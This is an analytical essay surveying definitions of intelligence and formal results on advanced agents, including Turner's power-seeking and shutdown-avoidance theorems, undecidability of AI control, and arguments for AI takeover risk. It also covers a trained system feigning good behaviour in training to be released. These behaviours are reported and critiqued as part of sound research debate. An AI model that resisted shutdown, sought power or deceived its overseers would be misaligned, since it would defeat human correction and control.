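Legg and Hutter compare their definition of intelligence to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any pattern. That definition is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every pattern. Researchers can also estimate universal intelligence without computing it exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a prototype test. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which is earlier and related, uses puzzles such as "a, d, g, j", where the next letter is m. He grades the puzzles' difficulty with a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity that takes running time into account, and he has tried the test on people.

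Universal intelligence therefore has the theorems and limits Adams asked for and, roughly, the test. So "intelligence" can be a technical term, and the better objection is that its definition depends on an arbitrary choice.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A job that takes one command in one language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter therefore have to pick a reference machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs, and their choice can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

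Suppose that only two environments matter. The first pays 1 to an agent that starts by pressing the left button and 0 to any other. The second pays 1 for starting with the right button. Agent A always presses left and agent B always presses right. If the first environment has complexity 1 and the second has complexity 3, then

- Υ(A) = 2^(−1) × 1 + 2^(−3) × 0 = 1/2
- Υ(B) = 2^(−1) × 0 + 2^(−3) × 1 = 1/8

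and A is four times as intelligent as B. Another reference machine might have a short command for the second environment and none for the first, which would swap the complexities. Then A scores 1/8 and B scores 1/2, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this, and point out that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any complexity. An agent with a large enough lead will therefore stay ahead after a switch. If the switch can multiply or divide each weight by at most four, scoring more than sixteen times as much as another agent is enough. A smaller lead can be reversed, and in the example two bits were enough to do so.

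Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem in this example, which has only two environments and two stupid agents, remains with all the computable environments and the best possible agent. For any version of AIXI, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to 0, while other agents score close to 1. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI that reasons with an unlucky reference machine can also score close to the minimum when its score is calculated with a normal one.

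They explain the unlucky case with a "dogmatic prior". If AIXI's reference machine has a very short program for a world that is normal while the agent does nothing, but permanently stops giving reward once it does anything else, AIXI starts out assigning that world a probability close to 1. It therefore does nothing unless it already expects so little reward that it has little to lose, and while it does nothing it can't discover that it was wrong. A system that only predicts doesn't have this problem because it sees the right answer after every guess, whatever it guessed, so odd starting assumptions cause only a limited number of mistakes.

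### Natural machines and robust rankings

Legg and Hutter propose using a simple reference machine. They expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on the ranking of highly intelligent agents. That is plausible, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that settles the matter. Markus Müller (not the philosopher who wrote with Cannon) imagined universal machines imitating one another at random, with shorter translations more likely. He looked for the long-run frequency of each machine and found that no stable set of frequencies exists.

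One could also start from an ordinary machine and admit only machines with short translations to and from it. Leike and Hutter object that somebody still has to choose the ordinary machine. Their figures suggest that this rule might also admit some machines it ought to exclude. A dogmatic machine, for instance, could make AIXI follow a fixed policy whenever AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. The translation in one direction needs only about ten bits. The translation in the other direction has to include the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

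A more cautious defender can trust only rankings that hold on many reference machines, but no ranking of two different agents holds on all of them. Some computable environment leads up to the first moment at which the two would act differently, then gives the maximum reward for one agent's choice and none for the other's. Another environment does the opposite. A reference machine can put nearly all its weight on either environment, so which agent ranks higher depends on the machine.

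Rankings may still hold on all the machines that anyone would seriously propose. Test designers can help by choosing suitable questions, as Hernández-Orallo did by including only puzzles with one answer much simpler than the others. This seems the best defence of the measure, but it makes the ordering partial, because agents with close scores can't be ranked.

Other critics object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, point out that the sum presupposes that success in one environment can make up for failure in another. They give the example of desert ants, which find their way home by tracking distance and direction.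 This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where it is better to use landmarks. The Legg–Hutter measure can rank the two kinds of navigator only because somebody has decided the relative weights of deserts and forests.

### Bennett's argument against intelligent software

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, draws a broader conclusion from Leike and Hutter's results. He thinks people who talk about intelligent software repeat Descartes's mistake of separating mind from body. Let f1 be a program, f2 the hardware that interprets it, and f3 the world in which it succeeds or fails. The outcome is f3(f2(f1)), so the same program can do well with one interpreter and badly with another. Bennett calls any claim about the performance of f1 alone subjective, and says this undermines claims about how a software superintelligence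 would behave.

Bennett is right that nobody can deduce what a program will achieve from the program alone. But people who fear superintelligence worry about programs running on real computers in the actual world. Once the computer (f2) and the world (f3) are fixed, the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, however hard it is to predict. His argument works better against someone who cites AIXI as proof that an unbeatable mind is possible in principle.

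Bennett proposes a replacement that treats the mind as part of its environment. He defines a task as a set of inputs and their correct outputs. While AIXI favours the simplest explanation of its experience, Bennett's ideal learner favours the "weakest" policy, the one that fits the examples while ruling out as little else as possible. He argues that if all tasks are equally likely, no other rule generalises better from few examples. From this he derives an upper bound on intelligence that no real system can reach, and he suggests that AGI will be "safer, but more limited, than has been theorised".

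Assuming that all tasks are equally likely is another choice of weights, though Bennett defends it by arguing that the environment does not favor any goal over another. Inferring "safer" from "more limited" also requires a premise about human intelligence, since a machine could be far below a theoretical limit and still be far more intelligent than people.

*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) gives an ordering that needs no weights. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the tasks the other can, and more. Most pairs go unranked because each can do things the other can't, as with a language model and a plumber.

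### Learning, human abilities and generality

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to its prior knowledge and experience. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred games to learn and the other needed ten million, the first counts as more intelligent, provided that its programmers didn't build in more chess knowledge. Roughly, Chollet gives credit for how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised, divides by prior knowledge plus experience, and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

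Chollet's formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, and Bennett considers it a descendant of Legg and Hutter's and subjective for the same reason. But the two definitions can give opposite results. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether a system succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large look-up table, so the table Maudlin described would be highly intelligent by their definition. It would have almost no intelligence by Chollet's, because somebody put in all the answers beforehand.

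*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) introduces "intelligence density", which is high when a system with a short description produces many independent outputs. The measure also depends, up to a constant, on the choice of universal machine. Legg and Hutter had argued against judging intelligence relative to resources. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

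*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each of which counts for 10% of the total score. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from patterns in people's test results.

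This definition is much easier to apply than Legg and Hutter's, but weighting the abilities equally is as much a choice as picking a reference machine. Suppose one system gets full marks for nine of the ten abilities and zero for storing long-term memories, while another gets 85% for everything. The first system scores higher overall, at 90% to 85%, though many employers would prefer the second because it can remember instructions from the day before.

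*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality instead of intelligence. It first defines generality as average performance over a range of tasks. Because that average depends on the choice of tasks, the paper then arranges tasks by difficulty and measures how widely a system's successes are spread, with a narrower spread counting as greater generality. This measure doesn't rank systems by what they can do, because it rates a machine that solves every problem up to difficulty 1 and none beyond as more general than one that solves every problem up to difficulty 10.

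### What a deduction could use

Each of these definitions gives "intelligence" one meaning, as long as an author uses it consistently. An author who defines intelligence as skill at predicting and steering events can't use a theorem about AIXI without showing that it applies to that skill too. Researchers haven't agreed on a single definition, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still describes an urgent need for one.

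Legg and Hutter's measure ranks every pair of agents once someone chooses a reference machine. The choice is arbitrary, but that doesn't make a deduction from the ranking invalid. A deduction about superintelligence also needs a score for people, because a superintelligence is by definition better than people. Legg and Hutter didn't know what that score would be. They noted that much of the human brain is specialised for processing human senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

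The link to effects in the world is weaker still. An environment of complexity K can contribute at most 2^(−K) to an agent's score. Our world surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could fail in it completely and lose less than 10^(−30) from its score. An agent that did well in so many simpler environments would probably not be helpless in ours, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Theorems about when agents seek power might supply part of the link.

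An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on its goals. Leike and Hutter mention a counterpart to AIXI that plans just as well but tries to get as little reward as possible, and so has the lowest score of all. If the rewards represent what people want, a brilliant machine with contrary goals, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear, could score near the bottom. Their defenders could instead score the machine by how well it achieves its own goals, but that would be a different measure from Legg and Hutter's.

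Chollet's definition doesn't link intelligence to achievement either, since a quick learner with no data or equipment may achieve less than a slow learner with a data centre. The definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors comes closest to describing something that people could recognise in practice, but its scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't measure how far a superintelligence exceeds us. It is more useful for the argument about jobs, though a full score wouldn't show whether the system could do physical work or whether it would cost less than a person.

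## What theorems about advanced agents prove

### Cowen's demand for a model

In a 2023 podcast interview, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who warn of AI catastrophe had never produced a formal model of it. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him contrasting this with COVID and climate change, where researchers have models that anyone can inspect and test against data. According to the programme's summary, which Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thinks the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom for a risk that is far from certain.

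Some people thought he was asking for the wrong thing. One commenter pointed out that ten million years ago, nobody could have built a data-tested model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. Others suspected that a modeller could get any answer by choosing the right assumptions.

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* models the risk using a textbook market. Each trader starts with some goods and always wants more of every good, and prices adjust until supply equals demand. One of the traders is a superintelligent AI, which can kill all the others before trading begins and take what they own. Suppose the AI starts with nine apples and one orange, a person starts with one apple and nine oranges, and both like an even mixture. If they trade, each can end up with five of each fruit, but if the AI kills the person, it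 gets ten of each. The essay sketches a proof that killing everybody else is always optimal for the AI, whatever the goods and the traders' tastes.

The author admits that this feels "almost like cheating". The AI in the model can kill everybody without giving anything up, and it cares only about the goods it consumes. Nobody produces anything, so it loses nothing when people die. A reader suggested adding production, since the AI might then do better by keeping people alive to work. The author concedes that the model has no bearing on whether a real AI could kill everyone. The author also considers the objection that people will choose a safer goal for the AI, and replies that nobody yet knows how to specify a goal that is both safe and useful, or how to give it to a machine. The model is meant to make sceptics state which assumption they reject, and it does that quite well.

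Economists have also modelled how much risk is worth accepting. *The A.I. Dilemma* weighs economic growth against existential risk, and Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner published *The Economics of p(doom)* in 2025. But a model of how much risk to accept doesn't explain why an AI would be dangerous.

Cowen was wrong if he meant that no relevant mathematics existed. Since at least 2015, researchers had been trying to prove the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different goals would pursue similar means. But Cowen was right that nobody had tested a model of the whole catastrophe against data, and the theorems don't provide such a test.

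### Why most rewards favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known of these theorems. In a simple example, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between three others, say chess, painting and gardening. A reward function gives each of the four outcomes a number, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest number.

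If the four numbers are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to rank highest. Staying on is therefore best in three cases out of four, because the agent has to be on to play chess, paint or garden. This holds even if the agent has no fear of death. Some critics, such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, had suggested that people who expect machines to seek power are imagining them as human. The example shows that the expectation can have another basis.

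Turner and colleagues count the ways to reassign a list of rewards among outcomes, so their theorems apply to any list and don't rely on a random draw. For example, any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and an outcome that requires staying on gets it in the other 18.

The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of an agent in state s is

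POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it made the best possible choices. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. E is an average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards relative to earlier ones. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

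Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that is on and can move straight to any of the three other outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

Turner and colleagues show that power, as they define it, can differ from what is best for the agent. In one small environment, going north gives the agent more power than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3), but north-east is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions and north for only one-third.

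### What the theorem assumes

The environment has to be a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. Rewards depend on states. The agent follows an optimal policy, so it never makes a mistake.

The environment also needs a kind of symmetry. The options that follow one action must include a copy of the options that follow the other, so that swapping the labels of some states would place the smaller set inside the larger. In the example, we can swap "off" with "chess", which leaves painting and gardening as extra options. Real environments rarely have such exact symmetry, and the paper notes that irregular chance events can make the condition hard to satisfy.

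The main result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. The long run matters because an agent that cared only about the next moment would compare being off with the state immediately after staying on. If rewards were drawn at random, each would be better half the time, and the three options further ahead would make no difference.

Finally, "most" means that, for any starting list of rewards, at least as many reassignments favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. This counts every reassignment equally, including ones no engineer would choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

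With these assumptions, Turner and colleagues can draw conclusions about environments much larger than the example. In the video game Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can die immediately or survive and go on to reach any of thousands of other final positions. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions over final positions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring system at all.

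Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents disempower other agents, and they caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### Agents that make mistakes

Trained systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the result does not depend on optimality. Their proof requires only that the procedure be "retargetable", which roughly means that if it picks something from the smaller set of outcomes, some change to its settings makes it pick from the larger set instead.

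A procedure that always maximises reward is retargetable, and so are some very unintelligent ones. The paper's examples include one that chooses an outcome at random and one that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. The new theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that walks into the ghost whatever its setting, because that procedure is not retargetable. The theorem also shows that if each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n variants that lead to the larger one, with no variant counted twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. In the case with four outcomes, n is 3.

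Turner and Tadepalli then connect retargetability with ability, using the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts in a room with a key, and there is a sword a few rooms away. Suppose an algorithm explores well enough to find both, and its designers give unequal positive rewards for the two items. If the key is worth more, the trained player might never leave the first room, but if the designers swap the rewards, it leaves to fetch the sword. An older algorithm called DQN explores so badly that it never learns to leave the first room, so no change of rewards can send it after the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want algorithms they can train for many tasks.

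This is probably the closest the power-seeking theorems come to a claim about capability. It suggests that incompetence kept the learning agents of 2022 from seeking power dangerously, as Turner and Tadepalli believed. Finding out what agents have done since then requires observation.

Engineers use reward as a signal to adjust a system during training, but the finished system need not be trying to get more of it, as Turner himself has argued. He and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. If so, the theorem applies to trained systems through those goals.

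Turner and Tadepalli also list cases in which their result should not worry anybody. An AI that shares human interests might preserve itself for our benefit, and we would want a map-making robot to avoid being switched off. They say that they have not proved that anyone will build a hostile power-seeker.

### From keeping options open to seizing power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the claim the argument for catastrophe requires, which is that agents with many different goals would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Power could help such agents, and they could even be likely to pursue some of it, without going that far. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's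 welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Turner and colleagues' definition of power makes this gap easy to miss. In their sense, an agent has more power if it is better placed to achieve its goals, which could be saving whales or helping people, so a benevolent agent would usually want power too. Keeping one's options open also doesn't always mean taking control. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

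Thorstad also objects that the shutdown result helps explain why people might fail to stop a machine that was already pursuing something terrible, but doesn't show that the machine would pursue anything terrible. That seems right, but the result is still useful, because many people's first response to the idea of a dangerous AI is that somebody would turn it off.

His most important objection is to the counting, because engineers don't draw a trained system at random from all the ways of shuffling its rewards. Thorstad imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values the outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. By the method used above, 18 of the 24 ways of shuffling these numbers would make him a criminal. That doesn't show he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made the decent ordering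 much more likely than the others. Adding more crimes to the list would barely change that.

The count also depends on how the world is divided into outcomes. Thorstad proposes replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains nine states and the outside world still offers chess, painting and gardening, then with independent random rewards the best outcome is in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. The odds are now three to one in favour of entering Dreamland, whereas with a single "off" state they were three to one in favour of staying on.

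A defender can reply that a sensible agent would value all nine dreams similarly because they are much alike. But then we can no longer legitimately shuffle the rewards freely, and we need a reason to think shuffling is any more legitimate for the outcomes outside the dreams. The choice of a reference machine raised a similar difficulty.

Thorstad also suggests, less convincingly, that engineers could remove the threat by teaching machines about Dreamland. A real Dreamland would run on a computer, so an agent that wanted to stay there might have a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

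Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would only bias agents towards certain choices, without guaranteeing that they make them. Bales and colleagues reply that his negative results also depend on random sampling, and that both sides should pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to do without any distribution over goals. It treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from premises about the agent's persistence. It concedes to Gallow that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction", because the direction of an incentive doesn't determine its strength, and a small incentive to avoid override might be outweighed by a stronger wish to obey.

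*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that in many situations we can't rank an agent's options by power. One option might bring money and another influence, for example, and which is more useful depends on the agent's goal. Convergence then doesn't help predict the agent's choice. According to the paper, convergence is likely to be more predictive where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This limits the theorems' usefulness, because part of the dispute is whether any AI will have such a chance.

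The remaining defence is that training will produce bad goals often enough, without claiming that it picks goals at random. Thorstad describes a real example of training gone wrong, in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems and are far from the kind of error that would lead a machine to disempower humanity. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, the answer was a refusal with sensible moral reasons.

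That answer is some evidence that language models can interpret instructions sensibly, but weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when taking actions rather than chatting. The key-collecting agent is equally weak evidence for the other side. Still, both are observations of trained systems, and resolving the dispute over bad goals requires far more of these than theorems.

### Programs that nobody can check

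The undecidability results are about whether people could know in advance that an AI is safe. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always report correctly whether it would ever do harm. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and does something harmful if and only if P finishes. So the checker could tell us whether any given program will finish.

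Deciding whether any given program will finish is the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. If some program could solve it, we could write another that uses the solver to predict whether it will itself finish, and then does the opposite. A perfect harm checker would have to solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, reports that Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem in 2021 to argue that people can't, in general, ensure control over intelligent machines. The result concerns what we can know about all possible programs, and we can't get a probability of catastrophe from it. If we replace doing harm with curing a disease, the same proof shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever cure a disease, but this doesn't imply that programs are likely to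 do so.

It also doesn't prevent us from verifying particular programs. A program that adds two numbers, prints the answer and stops is easy to check. A checker that never makes a mistake can exist if we allow it to answer "don't know", and a cautious company could refuse to run anything the checker doesn't clear. The company would then also reject some harmless programs, possibly including the most useful ones. Engineers can make such rejections less common by writing programs in a form that is easy to verify, though they can't easily do this for a large neural network after training it.

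Alfonseca and colleagues also relied on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes. Fox disputes this part of their argument. Some facts about a program, such as its length, don't depend on that function and are easy to check. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to machine traits in general, so it isn't necessarily impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. He adds that a formal proof may well be possible for certain systems and requirements, such as people's ability to switch a system off.

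Any such proof would need an exact statement of the requirement. Fox doubts this will be easy, since most of what we want from machines is vague until somebody tries to make it precise. "Harm" is at least as hard to define as "intelligence". A proof that a program never sends data outside its own computer would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the program is harmless, because people might still follow bad advice it displays on screen.

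Fox argues that no physical device, however intelligent, could compute anything that Turing's idealised computer cannot. A superintelligence would therefore face the halting problem too, and couldn't determine for every possible successor whether that successor would serve its purposes. It also couldn't be AIXI, which is uncomputable. But these limits don't guarantee safety, because designing a pathogen doesn't require solving the halting problem.

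### The premises that remain

None of these proofs includes a measure of intelligence. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for "highly intelligent agents", but a few lines of code can act optimally in the world with four outcomes, and a highly intelligent system might still make occasional mistakes in the real world. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers an agent that chooses at random. The undecidability proof applies to programs of every kind, regardless of how intelligent they are.

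This protects the theorems from Adams's complaint that "intelligence" is too vague to prove anything about. It also means that nobody can apply them to a real system just by showing that it is very intelligent. To get from the theorems on power-seeking to a catastrophe, one would have to add something like these premises:

1. The system makes decisions in a way that resembles an optimal or retargetable agent.
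2. Its training has given it goals for which it is worth keeping many options open, and none that weigh heavily enough against harming people.
3. It would keep more of the options it cares about by taking power from people than by cooperating with them.
4. It is able to take that power.

All four are claims about how engineers build and train AI systems and about the world in which companies deploy them.

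## The reply that no exact definition is needed

Adams asks for a concept of intelligence that could support theorems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they don't need one, because they can point to what worries them. Other writers have restated the case for concern so that it hardly uses the word "intelligence".

### A label for an observed difference

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that lets people develop drugs, write novels and walk on the moon. As evidence that the label refers to something real, they note that people won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over a period of thirty years, while chimpanzees won none. Their argument can therefore use the label while scientists are still debating what that something is.

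Their comparison with a forest fire, which burns people who know no chemistry, also applies to building AI. People made fires long before they understood combustion, so a company could build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that companies can build something they can't define.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the label based on what a machine can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. If an AI did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, the research would change the world just as much whether or not people called the AI truly intelligent.

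All this seems correct, and it shows that something can hurt us even if we have no definition of it. But a label learned from examples is less reliable for cases very different from those examples, and nobody has yet seen anything as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond chimpanzees.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) shares the worry but calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools might also do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so some of what we call intelligence may come from culture and technology. Finally, chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI.

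Yudkowsky and Soares offer definitions that they call very rough but good enough for their book. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another of the book's companion pages, they count an AI as superhuman if it has whatever separates humans from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and finding out what is true. Their argument relies on simple claims, such as that AI will at some point surpass humans and that powerful AIs will probably pursue goals stubbornly, because stubbornness is useful for many tasks. They say that we can see a truck coming towards us without a model of its engine.

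When Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence, they add the assumption that neither individuals nor groups of people can compete with such a machine in any practically important domain. They give their reasons in a later chapter of the book, but if a reader takes the assumption as part of the definition, the premise that a superintelligence would prevail over people becomes almost true by definition. The premise that somebody will build a superintelligence then becomes harder to support, because a company could build a machine that beats every individual scientist and still loses to a government. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this problem by adding that an AI could cause extinction without being that smart. If so, the premise about prevailing has to hold for the weaker machine, for which it is not true by definition.

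### Prediction and steering

When Yudkowsky and Soares want to be more exact, they define intelligence by the work it does. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but both turn some other kind of energy into motion, which makes them engines. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides the work of intelligence into prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome). The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers the game to checkmate.

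They think there is essentially one good way to score predictions. Suppose a forecaster believes that the sky is blue with probability 80% and grey with probability 20%. An obvious method is to award the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever turned out to be true. An honest forecaster then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. A forecaster who claims to be 100% sure of blue scores 0.8 on average, so this method rewards false confidence. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the honest forecaster 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 earned on grey days. Their conclusion is unaffected.)

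The remedy is to award the logarithm of the probability. All the scores are then zero or negative, and the best is the one closest to zero. With natural logarithms, the average scores are

- for reporting 80% and 20%: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50
- for reporting 90% and 10%: 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.54

The honest report scores best on average. Reporting 70% and 30% gives about −0.53, and claiming to be certain of blue gives minus infinity, because the sky is sometimes grey and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

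Other rules also reward honesty, but the logarithm has the further advantage that a forecaster gets the same total for answering one combined question as for two separate ones. For example, if the probability of a blue sky is 0.8, and the probability that the ground is dry when the sky is blue is 0.5, then the probability of both is 0.4, and ln 0.4 = ln 0.8 + ln 0.5. Developers use this rule to train language models to predict text.

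Yudkowsky and Soares infer that two minds with the same information will tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, since both are approaching the same facts. That is reasonable for any particular question, but the rule doesn't determine which questions belong on the test. If one forecaster is better at weather and another at elections, their total scores depend on how many questions of each kind the test includes, much as scores on Legg and Hutter's measure depend on the reference machine.

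For steering, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. The theorem applies to a person who can compare any two gambles and whose preferences never run in a circle. No prize is so good or so bad to her that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after we mix the same third gamble into both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can then give each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

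Suppose she gives a holiday a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a bicycle and a 60% chance of the holiday, the bicycle has a utility of 0.6, and she must prefer it to a 50% chance of the holiday. Somebody else might give the bicycle a utility of 0.2. Both people satisfy the conditions, and the mathematics doesn't favour either one's preferences.

A person who breaks the conditions can waste resources. Somebody whose preferences run in a circle might pay to swap a pear for a banana, the banana for an apple and the apple for a pear, and would end up with a pear again and less money. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we can roughly describe any mind that works well by its beliefs and its utility function. (The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so the claim about beliefs rests on other results.) They argue that such minds converge on accurate beliefs,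 which can be checked against reality, but could have almost any utility function. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, may be equally skilled.

They draw the lesson for engineers that more data and computing power may well fix an AI's bad predictions, but if an AI steers towards the wrong destination, making it more powerful only helps it get there. They also don't think a company could be safe by building a machine that only predicts, because good prediction takes planning. For example, a physicist who wants to predict how particles behave has to design an experiment, and may find halfway through that it needs stronger magnets.

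This definition avoids the equivocation that Müller and Cannon complained about, because it separates ability from goals from the start. But the theorem only describes consistent preferences and doesn't show that a trained machine will have them. If "outcomes" can include everything a thing ever does, even a stone fits the description, with a utility function that rewards lying still. And although the theorem doesn't restrict which utility function a machine has, training might, because engineers choose what to train on.

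Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a reason to think training might get goals nearly right. She compares learning human values with learning human faces. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs hardly ever do. If a system learned values that accurately, its goals might be about as close to ours as other people's are. Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard applies here too, since a system might learn what people want without having that as its goal. Grace acknowledges a bad case of this kind, in which a system with quite different aims behaves well in training so that people will release it. How often that would happen depends on the training methods and can't be inferred from the scoring rule or the theorem.

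### The argument without the word

Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares. He writes that "very little will rest on the term" intelligence, and invites readers who dislike it to substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

- advanced capability: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion
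- agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world
- strategic awareness: their models are good enough to represent what would happen if they gained power over people

He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only a Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a language model a planner, since it may have no objective that the plan would serve.

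Carlsmith admits that "advanced capability" is imprecise, because the tasks that bring power change with technology. His threshold is low enough to include some systems too weak to threaten anyone, and he says he has not yet heard of one that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapts his premises in similar terms. It counts AI systems as highly capable if they perform many important tasks at or above human level, and it replaces strategic awareness with the condition that systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are still in training.

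We can use the same method to test how much work "intelligence" was doing in the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares. Without the word, or "superintelligence", it might run:

1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform the best people at research, engineering, hacking, strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.
3. Training will give them objectives that they can achieve better if people lose power or resources, and their makers will not correct this in time.
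4. The systems' abilities will grow faster than people can build defences.
5. The systems will prevail over people, including people who have other AI systems to help them.
6. So catastrophe will follow.

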